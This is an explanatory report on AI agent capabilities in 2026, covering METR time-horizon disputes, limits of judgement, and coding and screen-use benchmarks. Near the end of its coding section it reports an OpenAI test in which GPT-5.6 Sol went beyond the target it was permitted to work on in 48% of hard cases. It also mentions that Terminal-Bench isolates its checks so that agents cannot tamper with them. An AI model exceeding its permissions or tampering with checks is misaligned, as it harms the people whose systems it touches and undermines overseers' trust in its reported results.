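Barry considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty. About 230 tasks have to cover lengths from one second to 30 hours, and a different selection could often have halved or doubled an agent's measured horizon. METR's published intervals account for this.

A few tasks can greatly affect the measured horizons of the strongest agents. About 15% of the suite is public, and when Barry left those tasks out, the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Other models' horizons generally changed by less than 10%. Nearly all of the drop for Opus 4.6 came from a few machine-learning research problems, which it had solved in 86% to 100% of runs and its predecessor had solved in at most half. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and Barry thinks the scores are legitimate.

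The human times are another weak point, and critics disagree about whether they are too high or too low. Barry estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length. The highest values in any noisy set of measurements tend to be too high, so the longest tasks in the suite are probably shorter than METR's figures for them. One correction for this would reduce the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but Barry cannot rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

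*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a LessWrong post of 29 November, found a bias in the opposite direction. METR averages only the successful human attempts. People who gave up or got the task wrong would presumably have needed longer, so leaving them out makes tasks look shorter than they are for a typical professional. Accounting for the failures raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The two corrections could largely cancel out, but nobody has yet combined them in one model.

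The post also considers a systematic error as large as the usual difference in speed between two people, which would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation ErnestScribbler tried.

The trend is robust to an error that scales all the human times equally, because it depends only on the ratios between horizons. If every human time in the suite were double what it should be, every horizon would be too, but the doubling time would stay the same. To affect the trend, the proportional error would have to vary with task length. ErnestScribbler names one way this could happen, which can't be tested with METR's published data. If METR gave the harder, longer tasks to more skilled people, the recorded times for those tasks are too short compared with the times for easier ones, and horizons have been growing faster than the chart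 shows.

Nguyen and Fithian questioned the more basic assumption that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. They reanalysed the results of 26 models on the 228 tasks using item-response theory, a set of statistical methods from educational testing. These methods use the record of who got which questions right to estimate the difficulty of each question and the ability of each test-taker at the same time.

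In their version, the log-odds of success are the AI model's ability minus a multiple of the task's difficulty. Difficulty depends on human time through a flexible curve called a spline, instead of METR's straight line. Each task, and each family of similar tasks, can be harder or easier than its human time suggests. The statistical model also accounts for how repeated runs by one agent on one task tend to have the same result.

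The resulting curve is close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, where the time a task takes a human barely predicts how difficult it is for an AI. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. On tasks held out from the fitting, the new model predicted success better than the straight-line version by every measure the two statisticians used.

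The estimates changed most for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mainly from the GPT-4 era, and some moved outside METR's original intervals. For the strongest models, the old and new curves almost coincide. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth, and they found that their ability scores, once rescaled, match METR's published horizons almost perfectly. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of how fast ability at these tasks has grown, even where a model's horizon in minutes is wrong.

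Their warning about longer tasks applies to the November update. The near-straight line may not continue beyond 30 hours. There may be another flat stretch, where horizons would rise quickly with little gain in ability, or a steep one, where horizons would stall while ability kept growing. A straight-line fit would not reveal either.

The choice of tasks and years has affected the doubling time more than errors in the human times have. Replacing the original suite with Time Horizon 1.1 shortened the doubling time since 2023 by about 20%, from 165 days to 131. Starting the trend in 2024 shortens it to 89 days. The data are even less reliable for predicting future growth. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) fitted four reasonable growth curves to the Time Horizon 1.1 results and found that they described the past about equally well but diverged sharply in the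 future. Moss also contends that METR's 80% horizons are wrong by an order of magnitude, far more than the factor of two that Barry got from trying other curves.

These disputes matter less for long-range forecasting than for deciding what work to give an agent today. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, an error of a factor of 2.3 shifts the date at which agents reach a given horizon by a little over four months, which is small in a forecast covering several years. But for someone deciding whether to give a six-hour job to an agent with an estimated horizon of six hours, the same error could mean that the true horizon is 3 hours or 14.

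### Cleaner tasks than real work

Even a perfectly measured horizon would apply only to tasks like METR's, which have clear instructions, need no knowledge from outside the task, and have results that a program can score. METR describes them as much "cleaner" than most paid work, which often depends on other people, earlier conversations and familiarity with an existing project. The human times are also limited because they reflect how long a new employee or a freelancer would need, and someone who already knew the project could be much faster. An agent with an eight-hour horizon therefore cannot necessarily do what an experienced employee does in a day.

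METR's original study found that agents did worse on messier tasks. In later work, METR found that agents scored substantially lower when it judged their results as a whole instead of relying only on automatic scoring. Code can pass every test and still be unfit to add to a project, for instance because it is badly documented.

METR has also estimated horizons in other fields and found similar exponential growth, but from very different starting points. It expects horizons to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. In a reply to readers of the AI news site Transformer, a critic of the chart objects that these other benchmarks cannot independently confirm the trend, because many also rely on guessed human times and unrealistic tasks, and AI companies train their models intensively to do well on all of them.

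In some fields, the time a task takes a person may not be a useful scale. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's own attempt with questions about videos, where the time a person needed had little to do with whether an AI succeeded. They also cite a 2026 study that found a weak connection across a broad range of workplace tasks. Figures that companies have published on their own staff's use of agents have strengthened the objection. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) puts these figures far below extrapolations from METR's chart.

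## What can agents not do because of limits in reasoning and judgement?

Current models reason well enough to settle some of the most famous open questions in mathematics. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with Anthropic's model Claude. It is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct a day later in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem about networks, by July.

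A Lean proof is an extreme case of a verifiable task, one whose result a program can check quickly. The newsletter Understanding AI points out that most AI benchmarks use verifiable tasks. Much paid work can't be checked this way. A manager who chooses between two products may wait a year to learn whether the choice was good, and will never learn how the other product would have sold. In this section, judgement means making choices like this, such as what to work on, which evidence matters, and whether a plan still makes sense. Agents are much worse at these choices than their success with proofs suggests.

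In June, METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model generally did better than an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and it solved some tasks that every public model METR had tried had failed. But it still occasionally misread nuanced instructions, and on a separate, open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information.

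The models had improved by the autumn, but the best evidence of this came from verifiable work. METR (2026) concluded that Claude Mythos 5.2 was a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 "on verifiable tasks". It relied mainly on information from Anthropic and on one test, Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, a constrained version of a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. Performance is measured by the time taken to reach a target score. METR (2026) had used the same test on Mythos 5.1 in September, along with Sunlight, a test that involves open-ended research and a written report.

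### METR's judgement tasks

METR's November 2026 update, by Kinniment and colleagues, includes tasks that require judgement and matter for automating AI research. Newsroom America, summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers, who design evaluations themselves, graded the designs. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments.

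METR's employees did not consider any of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Yet Newsroom America also reports that METR rates newer models, such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year ago. Both findings can be true if the bar is a minimum standard that a design can meet without being useful.

It is harder to say how bad this result is, because Newsroom America gives no human score for comparison. Most first ideas from human researchers might also be of no use to METR. On the philosophy task, the models fell short of the human comparison, though Newsroom America does not say by how much. Scores for philosophical arguments presumably depend on people's opinions, since no program can establish which argument is better. A model could therefore lose marks for reasoning badly or for reasonably disagreeing with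 the people who set the standard.

Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. One likely reason is the time needed to mark them. Six runs on each of the 228 tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 produce 1,368 results that a program can mark. If an expert needed an hour to assess each AI-designed evaluation, assessing 1,368 of them would take most of a working year for one model. Judgement tasks will therefore probably have small samples, and the change from "clearly below" to "borderline above" may be about as precise as such measurements get for now.

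### Why training might favour tasks with a check

The usual explanation for the gap is how developers train models. A model first learns to predict text. Developers then improve it with reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, receives a score for each attempt, and becomes more likely to act as it did in the attempts that scored well. The score can come from a proof checker or a known answer for mathematics, and from running tests for code.

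One common method has the model attempt the same problem several times and compares the attempts. If attempt i gets a reward rᵢ of 1 for passing and 0 for failing, then over k attempts

advantage of attempt i = rᵢ − (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₖ) / k.

Training makes the model more likely to repeat choices from attempts with a positive advantage and less likely to repeat choices from attempts with a negative one. Suppose two of eight attempts pass. The average reward is 0.25, so each pass has an advantage of +0.75 and each failure has an advantage of −0.25. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

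A model that solves a problem with probability p learns from eight attempts only if some succeed and some fail, which happens with probability 1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸. This is 99% when p is 50%, but only 8% when p is 1% or 99%. Developers therefore need many problems that the model sometimes solves. Mathematics and programming provide them, because people or software can produce new problems in great numbers and a computer can check the answers within seconds or minutes.

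It is hard to get enough scores to train a model to choose research directions. A training batch of 1,000 problems with eight attempts each needs 8,000 scores. If a person had to pursue each proposed direction for six months to judge it, one batch would take 4,000 years of human work. Even then the scores would be poor, because a project's success also depends on luck and on the talent of the person doing the work.

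Developers can instead ask experts or another model to rate proposals immediately. Suppose these raters pick the better of two proposals 60% of the time, while a set of software tests picks the better of two programs 99% of the time. Chance would give 50%, so the raters' advantage over chance is 10 percentage points and the tests' is 49. The number of comparisons needed to average out noise grows with the inverse square of that advantage, so the raters would have to make about 24 times as many comparisons as the tests. More ratings would not remove a bias that the raters share. If most of them prefer confident prose, the model learns to write confidently, whatever the merit of the proposal.

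Training on verifiable problems also gives the model little practice at choosing the question, finding the necessary facts or deciding what counts as success, because someone has already done all three. On METR's open-ended research task, Mythos 5 focused on the wrong metrics and the wrong information, as one would expect from such training.

### Does skill at verifiable tasks carry over?

This explanation is still a hypothesis, and its simplest version does not easily account for the Riemann proof. Finding a long proof requires many choices about which approaches are worth pursuing, and these choices can't be checked immediately the way a finished proof can. Reinforcement learning can improve them indirectly, because attempts that pursue promising ideas reach a correct proof more often. It may therefore teach some judgement, at least where the result can eventually be checked.

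However, some of the judgement in this case was human. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) reports Alpöge's account that he guided the approach until Claude outpaced him near the end. Nobody had to decide whether the problem was worth solving, because mathematicians had agreed for more than a century that it was.

There is also some evidence that models have become good at work nobody can check quickly. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) asked Claude Fable 5.2 to launch a business that would earn at least $20,000 a year for no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. It screened 22 ideas and chose a service that would tell equipment sales representatives about local governments' park and water projects before the projects went out to bid. It then read public agendas from 201 city and county governments to produce the service's first issues.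 Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, says he would have been impressed by such a plan from a team of MBA students at the end of a semester. But he stopped the project at a demonstration, so he never tested the plan with customers.

Comparisons suggest that much of agents' skill on benchmarks does not carry over to ordinary work. OpenAI reported in November that its models did worse on tasks its employees assigned than on the easier, more verifiable tasks in METR's original suite. Naam calculates that, at 80% success, time horizons extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure. Since the employees' tasks were both harder and less verifiable, we can't tell from this gap how much each difference contributed. The models may also have lacked background knowledge that every employee had. A new recruit to METR might likewise design a useless evaluation because they didn't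 know a colleague had already tried something similar.

The history of training provides another partial test. If reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks were the main cause of progress, much more of it should have brought a jump, at least on those tasks. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) writes that he had found the arguments for such a jump fairly compelling, especially for easily verified programming. By August 2025, he judged that progress on software tasks had been perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate, with no very large jump, despite a large increase in reinforcement learning. This suggests that developers could not get large gains simply by training more, even in the fields best suited to it. It does not refute the hypothesis, which concerns where models improve more than how fast.

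A proper test of the hypothesis would train copies of one model on different amounts of verifiable work, then compare their judgement on tasks that experts grade without knowing which copy did them. The evidence so far comes from comparing finished products, which differ in many other ways. It fits a moderate version of the hypothesis, in which judgement improves along with verifiable skills but lags well behind them. The rise in METR's grades for evaluation design also fits this version, though the newer models may also have been trained for such tasks.

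### Learning the rules of an unfamiliar game

A deeper cause of poor judgement could be that models do well only in situations that resemble their training, and have trouble forming a plan when they don't know the rules. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, tests this with turn-based puzzle games that come without instructions. The agent has to try moves, work out what they do, infer the goal of each level, and plan how to reach it. People can solve all the games. ARC Prize measures whether an agent completes levels and how many moves it uses compared with people.

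GPT-5.6 Sol's score tripled after OpenAI changed two settings in the scaffold. One kept the model's earlier reasoning available on later turns, and the other turned on compaction, which condenses a long record so that the model can continue. Early scores had seemed to show a serious weakness, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so badly that OpenAI was puzzled, given the model's success in mathematics. With the new settings, it solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

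ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a similar difference for a later model. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in ARC Prize's standard scaffold, where the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. It scored 99.9% in a scaffold that preserves its reasoning between turns, which ARC Prize calls a provider adapter. It also used fewer moves than the median human tester on 96% of levels. ARC Prize observed that the model turned a game's mechanics into logical rules and invented its own shorthand to track the game's state.

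| Date in 2026 | System | ARC-AGI-3 score |
|---|---|---|
| August | Claude Opus 5, model baseline | 30% |
| August | Claude Opus 5 in NVIDIA's AVO agent system | 100% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, standard scaffold | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, provider adapter | 99.9% |
| December | Tufa Labs, competition winner | 72.56% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra, provider adapter | 100% |

The August figures come from NVIDIA (2026), which tested its own system under different conditions, so they are not directly comparable with the others. The December figures come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. Tufa Labs won a separate competition whose winning programs can all run offline.

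The best agents can therefore learn unfamiliar rules and plan with them, provided they can remember what they have worked out. In the standard scaffold, Astra's score rose from 38.6% at medium reasoning effort to 62.7% at the maximum. With the adapter, it was above 98% at both settings. The extra effort may have helped the model rediscover what it had failed to write down. If so, its scores in the standard scaffold were lower partly because of a small failure of judgement in deciding which notes would matter later.

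But these games provide little evidence of how well agents judge without feedback. Every move has a visible result, and finishing a level confirms that the agent guessed the goal correctly, whereas an agent choosing a research topic gets neither form of feedback.

### Not noticing that the plan is wrong

An agent also has to notice when a task is based on a false assumption. Suppose a shop's owner asks an agent why a price rise drove customers away, but the sales records show that most of them had left a month before the rise. The agent could analyse the prices correctly and still produce a useless report. Every query would run without an error, so the agent would discover the problem only by checking the dates, which nobody had asked it to do.

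Better execution hardly helps when the plan is wrong. For example, an agent that starts with a wrong plan in 20% of jobs, never notices, and carries out a right plan successfully 99% of the time would succeed in 79% of jobs. Perfect execution would raise this to only 80%, while noticing and correcting three out of four wrong plans would raise it to 94%. This fits the finding by Wang and colleagues that bad plans were especially damaging.

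Mollick asked Fable 5.2, a current model, to recreate a notoriously demanding literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941 as something fun. The model had other agents criticise every word and compare its claims with the sources, and Mollick found no major errors. But the first version was a joyless fifteen-week course with tests. After he complained, the model made a childish game about ringing bells. When he asked it to explain a poem's rhythm or choice of words, it wrote confident readings without considering what Auden had said about them.

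The model fixed each fault within minutes once Mollick described it, but it had not noticed any of them itself. Its checks were good at finding factual mistakes but apparently poor at finding misunderstandings of what he wanted. He wonders whether some of this was a difference in taste or his own failure to specify the task. That may well explain the bells, but it explains the readings less well, because the model had gathered Auden's published scholarship for the same project and could have consulted it.

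The business plan contained a more practical version of the same fault. Fable seemed to assume that the infrastructure for running the service would be easy to create, but Mollick found that it was not yet in place. The model did rate the plan as risky, with a 20% to 40% chance of success, but a general estimate of risk does not show which assumption to examine. These are one user's experiences, and nobody knows how often such faults occur. Epoch AI found a related weakness when it tested models on its own research work in November 2026. The models preferred their own output to better human work, which would make an agent a poor judge of whether its plan needs changing.

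### What is out of reach, and what is only uncertain

As of December 2026, these limits probably prevent agents from completing long projects in which they must set the direction, decide what counts as progress, and notice their own mistakes without help. In June METR judged Mythos 5 likely unable to "fully and reliably" automate research on leading AI projects lasting several weeks. METR was less sure about Mythos 5.2 but still thought it unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development. Agents probably also can't run a business with 20 minutes of supervision a month. An agent may do most of the individual jobs well, but a wrong decision about what to sell can waste all that work.

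On shorter tasks, these limits make good results uncertain rather than impossible. Agents can draft a business plan, propose an experiment or build a course, and the draft is sometimes as good as an expert's. The person who asked for it then has to judge its quality, which may take a professor a few minutes for a website and a research group several months for a new line of work. Delegation makes most sense when a good result is much easier to recognise than to produce. METR's staff could see that the AI-designed evaluations were of no use to them, so they lost only the time it took to read them. A company gains much less from an agent that proposes fifty research directions if it cannot tell the good ones from the bad.

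## What can agents not do because of limits in writing code?

An agent can quickly find out whether its code works, which it cannot do when choosing a research topic. Agents also do much of their other work by programming. In Terminal-Bench, a test of agents that work by typing commands, the finished work includes databases, spreadsheets, musical scores and design files for physical parts, as well as programs. Suppose a user wants monthly totals for ten thousand invoices. An agent could read the invoices one by one and make the kind of errors NVIDIA's experiment measured, or it could write a short program that adds them up exactly. But if the program reads 3 April as 4 March, some totals will be wrong, and a user who does not read code may never notice.

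### How a coding test works

Most coding tests are modeled on how programmers maintain open-source software. A repository stores the code and a history of every change. Someone files a written report of a fault, called an issue. Someone else writes a patch, a set of changes to the code, and submits it as a pull request. The maintainers, who are responsible for the repository, review the patch and either merge it into the main version or ask for changes.

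SWE-bench, which researchers at Princeton released in 2023, turned 2,294 such issues from 12 Python repositories into test problems. In one of them, Django, a framework for building websites, searched its database for a user even when it had received no username. The agent gets the issue and the repository as it stood before the fix, and writes a patch. A program then runs two sets of tests that the agent has not seen. Tests in the first set fail on the old code and should pass once the fault is fixed. Tests in the second set pass on the old code and should still pass afterwards, to check that the patch broke nothing else. The agent solves the problem only if its patch passes every test in both sets.

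Programmers wrote most of these tests to check one particular patch, so the tests can reject a different patch that works just as well. To reduce such errors, OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 problems, and in August 2024 it published 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified. AI companies soon routinely reported scores on it when they released a model.

### Why the standard test wore out

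OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because the model o3 had not solved them consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found that 59.4% of the audited problems had faults that made them extremely difficult or impossible to solve.

The most common fault was a test that required an arbitrary detail. In one problem, the tests import a function called get_annotation, a name that does not appear in the issue, so a correct patch that uses another name fails. Other tests checked work the agent had not been asked to do. For example, the human patch for a bug in a mathematics library fixed three issues at once. The agent saw only one of them but had to pass the tests for all three.

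The audit found about 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the set. The research group Epoch AI had earlier estimated 5% to 10%. A model that failed all 82 could score at most about 84%, but Claude Fable 5 scored 95.0% in June 2026, according to Digital Applied (2026), so it must have passed at least 57 of them.

Newer models may be better at guessing what a test checks, but some older ones had certainly seen answers. When OpenAI's testers gave GPT-5.2 a fragment of the Django issue, it reproduced the programmer's fix, including the exact condition added to the code. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash also recalled fixes from the benchmark, whose problems and solutions are public.

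In February 2026 OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, which has longer and more realistic tasks. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks then reached 80.3%, up from 23.3% eight months earlier. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew the recommendation after another audit. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as suspect. AI agents and a researcher judged 200 of them broken, while a separate panel of engineers judged 249 broken. Overall, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are faulty. Some have tests that reject correct patches, and others test too little to catch incomplete ones, so nobody can correct a score of 80% by adding or subtracting a fixed amount.

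### Two current tests

No single benchmark has replaced SWE-bench Verified. Terminal-Bench gives the agent a working computer and a task such as debugging a program or configuring a system. When the agent stops, software copies the finished files to a separate environment and checks them there, which makes it harder for the agent to tamper with the check. The organisers revise the tasks as agents get better at them. Version 4.0, from August 2026, has 66 tasks and allows eight hours for each.

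The table gives the share of tasks that each of five models solved on three versions of Terminal-Bench. The figures for the first two versions come from Terminal-Bench, and those for the third come from Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0*.

| Model | Version 2.1 | Version 3.0 | Version 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 83.8% | 33.8% | 44.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.9% | 21.1% | 23.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 78.4% | 20.8% | 21.5% |
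| GPT-5.6 Luna | 75.7% | 14.3% | 17.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 74.6% | 14.6% | 12.4% |

On Terminal-Bench 2.1, the five models score almost the same, but on version 4.0 the best solves more than three times as many tasks as the worst. Fable 5 gained about 11 points between the last two versions, although the model had not changed. Terminal-Bench had removed eight tasks, repaired others and adjusted the time and computing power available. The testers may also have run the model differently.

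In the autumn of 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led version 4.0 with 64.8% (±3.1 points), followed by Claude Sonnet 5.5 with 61.8%. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol both scored 58.2%. This ranking predates Claude Fable 5.2, which came out on 9 November (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*). By 26 November, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) already described version 4.0 as saturated.

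MirrorCode, which Epoch AI developed with METR, tests much larger jobs. The agent has to rebuild an entire program without seeing its source code. It can run the original any number of times, read the documentation and study example tests, but it has no internet access. Its version must produce exactly the same output as the original on hundreds or thousands of tests, about a third of which the agent has never seen. Epoch AI counts a task as solved only if every test passes. For its current ranking, Epoch AI uses 15 medium and large programs, each in two programming languages, and gives the agent three attempts of up to seven days each.

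In Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a biology toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI believes the job would take an engineer without AI between 2 and 17 weeks. The best versions failed only one of the 2,001 tests, on a rarely used command for editing dates, but under the strict rule they still count as failures.

The Decoder reports in *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* that at launch Opus 4.7 led with 56% and every model failed on the most complex programs. Those scores are not comparable with the current ranking, which uses different programs and budgets. Models had probably seen some of the original source code in training, but Epoch AI doubts that memorisation explains most of the results, because models rebuilt some programs they showed no sign of having memorised and failed to rebuild others they had memorised.

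An agent working on MirrorCode can always find out what its program should do by running the original. Few programming jobs come with such a complete specification.

### What maintainers reject

Hidden tests check how a program behaves, but maintainers also care whether the next person to work on the code can understand it, whether it follows the project's conventions, and whether it includes unnecessary changes.

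For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the SWE-bench repositories reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 issues. The patches came from five models, of which the oldest was Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest was Claude Sonnet 4.5. All but 31 of the AI-written patches had passed the hidden tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged years before. METR did not tell them who had written each patch.

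| | AI patches | Human patches |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the hidden tests | about 56% | 100% |
| Maintainers would merge | about 21% | 68% |

The AI percentages are shares of all attempts, derived from METR's counts and the average gap of 35 percentage points it reports. On these figures, the maintainers would have merged a little over a third of the AI patches that passed the tests.

The maintainers also rejected about a third of the human patches, all of which a maintainer had previously accepted, so some rejections must reflect different tastes or changed standards. METR adjusts for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 68%, the rate for human patches. A model with a 34% acceptance rate, for example, gets an adjusted score of 50%. The average gap between the test pass rate and the maintainers' acceptance rate then falls to 24 points, and about half of the AI patches that pass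 the tests still fail review.

METR sorted the rejections by main reason: the patch did not properly fix the problem, it broke other code, or its quality was poor, for instance because it was wordy or ignored the project's standards. The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more passing patches from it that did not actually work. With Claude Opus 4, many attempts that would have failed the tests with earlier models failed only on quality, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mostly on quality. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on quality than the Anthropic models.

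These results do not set an upper limit on what the models could do. Each agent had one attempt, whereas a human programmer would normally revise a patch after the maintainer's comments, and METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the faults. However, METR asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which favoured the agents. There is weak evidence that acceptance has been improving 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but most of that difference disappears when the comparison includes only models that were the best of their time.

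In a smaller comparison in 2025, METR also found that agents score lower when people judge the whole result. It used 18 tasks, one model and METR's own staff as reviewers. Those tasks were much harder than the ones in the 2026 study: the patches written by humans changed more than 500 lines on average, compared with about 17 in 2026. The gap between working code and acceptable code therefore appears in both small repairs and large changes.

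The best evidence that a year of newer models had not closed this gap by June 2026 comes from FrontierCode, a benchmark by Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes 150 tasks that maintainers of 36 repositories helped to build, spending more than 40 hours on each task. The maintainers decided which faults would block a merge in their own project. A patch with any such fault scores zero, and other patches earn points for qualities such as readability.

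The software checks whether an agent's own tests are useful by running them on the original, faulty code, where they should fail. Another check limits which files the patch may change. A language model judges style and adapts the reference tests to harmless differences, such as function names, which avoids the get_annotation problem.

One task asks the agent to send every warning in a program through a single new function. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines directly. Users would see the same message either way, so an ordinary test would pass. But if a programmer later changed the function to save warnings in a file, it would save only the first line of this one. The maintainer had classified this as a fault that should block the code from being merged.

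Opus 4.8 scored 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50. These scores imply about 87% on the easiest 50, close to the 88.6% that Digital Applied lists for it on SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5.5 scored 6.3% on the hardest 50. Later models have improved but still lose marks for taste. Snorkel AI ranks models on Senior SWE-bench by a "tasteful solve rate", and Opus 5.5 led in the autumn with 39.3%.

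Agents can also write code that works but is insecure. *GPT-6 Astra on Codex* (Compagna, 2026) tested agents' code on real tasks for both function and security. GPT-6 Astra passed the functional check 82.1% of the time and the security check 34.1%. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 87.2% and 36.9%. At most about two-fifths of either model's working solutions were therefore secure. Compagna's employer, Endor Labs, sells security products and so has an interest in such findings, but the gap between the two rates is large. A user who only tries out the finished program would not notice the security flaws.

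### A better model may not be a better programmer

The most capable model overall is not always the best at code. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and also calculates scores for separate fields. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that after its release in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led the overall index with 166, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 164. Astra also set a record of 170 in mathematics, but in software engineering it scored 164, behind Fable 5.1 with 167.

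Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) found nearly the reverse pattern in Astra's progress. On its general index, Astra scored 61, no better than GPT-5.6 Sol and five points below Fable 5.1. On its coding index, Astra scored 67, two points above GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra can look like a strong generalist that is weaker at code or like a model that has mainly improved at code, depending on which benchmarks go into each average. Both organisations still put Fable 5.1 ahead in coding, and it scored 70 on the Artificial Analysis index.

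The split seems to have continued with the November models. Kan and colleagues tested them on GDPx, which has 206 difficult tasks from 11 fields. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall with 19.3%, against 16.4% for Fable 5.2, but Kan and colleagues judged Astra bad at software engineering. Epoch AI changed how it calculates its index in the same month (Barry, 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*), so index scores from before and after the change may not be comparable. Someone choosing a model for programming should look at coding results, and preferably try the model on their own code.

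### Which coding work to hand over

The evidence supports giving agents work that is clearly specified, is covered by good tests, and can be done in a copy of the system. Examples include fixing a bug that a test reproduces and rewriting a program whose old version is still available for comparison. *Agents on Rails* (Kryukov and Petrov, 2026) tested Fable 5.1 on 21 tasks in Ruby on Rails, a popular framework for websites. The model succeeded in 58 of 63 runs and solved 20 tasks at least once. Since each task was run three times, it must have solved 18 or 19 of them in all three runs, which shows good reliability as well as capability.

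The same model did much worse on private company code. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) used ten tasks from commercial systems, such as getting bills right, calculating taxes and migrating customers. Fable 5.1 scored highest, at 38.8%. The result is consistent with agents depending on information that a public framework documents thoroughly and a company often does not, though ten tasks are very few and they may have been harder than the Rails ones. For example, a billing system might round one old customer's invoices differently because of a promise made by phone years ago. If an agent removed that rule while cleaning up the code, its changes could pass every test and still produce the wrong bill.

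Size alone is less of an obstacle, since Opus 4.7 could rebuild nearly all of a 16,000-line program. Large undocumented systems are difficult because the agent cannot tell, even from its tests, which strange behaviours are faults and which are requirements. Agents can still make useful small changes to these systems if someone who knows the system reviews them. The maintainers' reviews suggest that writing down a project's rules would help with requirements that otherwise go unstated, but the agents in FrontierCode had written guidelines and still broke rules that the maintainers considered essential.

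These benchmarks hardly test whether agents make irreversible changes to live systems. Terminal-Bench and MirrorCode run agents in disposable, isolated environments, so an agent that deletes a database and one that leaves a bug unfixed both score zero. A 65% pass rate therefore doesn't show how much damage the other 35% of runs would have done to a real company.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a test of whether models would go beyond the target they had permission to work on when a task was difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without the safeguards used in the finished product, and GPT-6 Astra in none. That is a large improvement, but an agent can also do great harm within its permissions. For example, an agent with permission to update a customer database may write a faulty command that overwrites every address. Until there is better evidence, it is safer to have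 the agent write such a change and test it on a copy, and to have a person with a recent backup run it on the real database.

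## What can agents not do because of limits in understanding images and screens?

An agent can change a database by writing code because the database accepts commands. Many other programs, such as an old expenses portal or a phone app, offer only buttons and text boxes, so an agent has to operate them by looking at the screen. The best agents now outperform people at this on one test of Linux desktops, but do much worse than people on iPhones and Macs.

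### From screenshot to click

Suppose an agent needs to press a Save button. The scaffold takes a screenshot and sends it to the model with the task and a record of recent steps. The model's image encoder divides the screenshot into small patches and converts each into numbers that the model can process alongside text. The model works out what the program is showing, decides what to do next, and finds the button, a step researchers call grounding. It then writes a click command with the button's position in pixels. Software carries out the click, waits for the program to respond, and takes a new screenshot.

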